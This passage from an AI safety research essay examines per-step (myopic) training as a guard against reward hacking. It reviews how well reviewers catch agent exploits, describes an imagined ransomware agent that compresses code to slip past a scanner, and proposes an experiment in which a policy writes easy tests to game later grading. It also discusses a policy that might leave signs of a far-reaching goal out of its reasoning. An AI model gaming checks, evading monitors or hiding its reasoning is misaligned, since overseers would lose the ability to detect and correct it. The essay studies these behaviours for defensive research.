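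- *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply on episodes longer than 32,000 tokens. Judges often overlooked a violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns.
- Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked AI research agents to locate the exploit in a research transcript, and found that they could not do so well enough.

Much of the reviewer's success may come from agents that describe their cheating. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) set its reviewer to raise false alarms on 5 percent of honest episodes. At that setting, the reviewer caught 82 percent of exploits when it could see the agent's reasoning and 44 percent when it could see only the actions and their results. If 1 percent of 10,000 episodes contained an exploit, the reviewer without the reasoning would flag 44 exploits and 495 honest episodes, so about one flag in twelve would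 be right. Those flags can still help find cases to inspect by hand, but they are a weak basis for declaring a policy safe.

Training on the reviewer's verdicts could make the reviewer even less useful. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending ransomware, which a scanner of outgoing code detects. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra reward for compressing the code unless doing so looked useful to the overseer. Keeping the reviewer's verdicts out of the reward avoids the problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both step-level counts, to locate violations, and episode-level results, to decide on release.

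### What researchers have already run

The closest published experiment uses a benign task, medical diagnosis. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a simulated patient with one of 32 diseases and 25 medical tests to choose from. Twenty-four of the tests fell into three groups of eight, and only one group was informative for any given patient. The remaining test revealed which group was informative but nothing about the disease. It is a set-up step because its only benefit is to make the next test more useful.

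The model earned reward for the information it gained about the disease. With reward for only the present test, it chose tests that might be informative immediately. With reward that also counted the next test, it learned to start with the set-up test almost every time. The result for a patient depends on how many tests the model may use:

| Tests used | Correct diagnoses, one-step reward | Correct diagnoses, two-step reward |
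|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

This experiment supports the claim that per-step reward gives a language model no incentive to prepare, but it is a weak test of whether a policy might prepare anyway. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and wrote no reasoning, and the names of the tests gave no clue to their purpose, so it had no habit or plan to carry over from pretraining. Each method also had only one training run.

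Kriz and colleagues trained a larger model with reasoning on the game of Twenty Questions. Adding the next question's reward to each question's own reward increased the information gained by only about 0.017 bits per question over three questions. The model trained on one-step reward may already have been planning, or planning may help little in this game. A simulation with GPT-5 suggests that planning can help somewhat, since choosing the first question for its value over two questions left 25.8 possible animals on average, compared with 28.0 when choosing it for immediate value. The training results can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody varied what the model expected later questions to earn.

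*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* varied the approval and the horizon, but only in the gridworld. No published study seems to have trained a current reasoning model on per-step reward in a task where the set-up steps reduce immediate reward by a known amount.

### The missing experiment

A suitable task would be the long version of the tests-and-code task, in which each step's tests grade the next step's program. Easy tests would again add 0.5 to that program's score. A fixed procedure should score the tests, since a language model's own preferences might affect its scores. The procedure could count how many deliberately broken programs each set of tests rejects, and subtract an exact penalty if the set rejects too few.

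The experiment would vary three things:

1. **Cost of the set-up step.** Easy tests earn 0, 0.02 or 0.1 less than thorough ones. A policy that weighs the next reward would need a w above 0, 0.04 or 0.2 to write them.
2. **Memory.** With memory, the policy sees the step number, its earlier reasoning and the tests that will grade its program. Without it, the policy sees only the problem description, and can't tell which step it is on.
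3. **Credit.** Half the runs use per-step training and half use ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

That makes 12 combinations, or 60 training runs with five per combination. Before training begins, the researchers should measure how often the model writes easy tests. If it almost never does, some runs should start from a copy that has already learned the exploit, because otherwise the model will have nothing to unlearn.

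After training, the researchers would test each policy in situations that training never included. They might ask it to choose the data on which someone will later judge its statistical model, or give it write access to a log of its own work. They could also change the announced rewards in the original task, for example by making easy tests cost only 0.01. The possible causes predict different results under per-step training:

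| Cause of easy tests | Effect of cost during training | Effect of removing memory | Most telling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests' own reward | Random drift at 0, few at higher costs | Little | Give easy tests a bonus of 0.02, and they should spread |
| Selection between policies | Strongest at 0, weak once training has removed the variation | Little | Keep the best run by total reward, then by hidden tests |
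| Credit for the previous step's effects | Can survive a cost if successive choices correlate strongly | Needed for the effect | Switch to a learning rule that pools rewards, then add context swapping |
| Habits from pretraining | Stay at 0, fade slowly at 0.02 and faster at 0.1 | Less continuation of earlier exploits | Remove the later reward, and the habit should remain |
| Spread through shared weights | Grows at 0 as the policy learns to cut corners in code | Little | Train only the programs and see whether the tests change |
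| A goal of high total reward | Stays at 0, corrected at higher costs | Little for a two-step exploit | Remove the later reward, and the easy tests should stop |
| Superrational reasoning | Stays at 0, trained away at higher costs | Makes it more likely | Say that another model took the previous step, and it should stop |

The last two causes are easy to confuse because a policy might mention its future steps in either case. One way to tell them apart is to have a different model take the previous step. A policy that wants a high total reward will still write easy tests, while an evidential reasoner that wants only its own reward will have no reason to. This check would not reliably identify an updateless reasoner, which may behave like the policy that wants a high total.

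The runs where preparing an exploit loses no reward would show whether a policy keeps an exploit that training never discourages. The runs where it loses 0.1 matter more for safety. If the policy writes thorough tests throughout training, then prepares exploits in a new setting where doing so loses less reward, its good behaviour depended on the size of the loss. The checks on announced rewards would help show whether a habit or a goal was responsible.

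A policy protecting a far-reaching goal could still behave well in every condition if it mistook the evaluation for more training. Researchers could check its reasoning for signs of this, but per-step training reinforces the reasoning along with the action, so the policy might have learned to leave those signs out.
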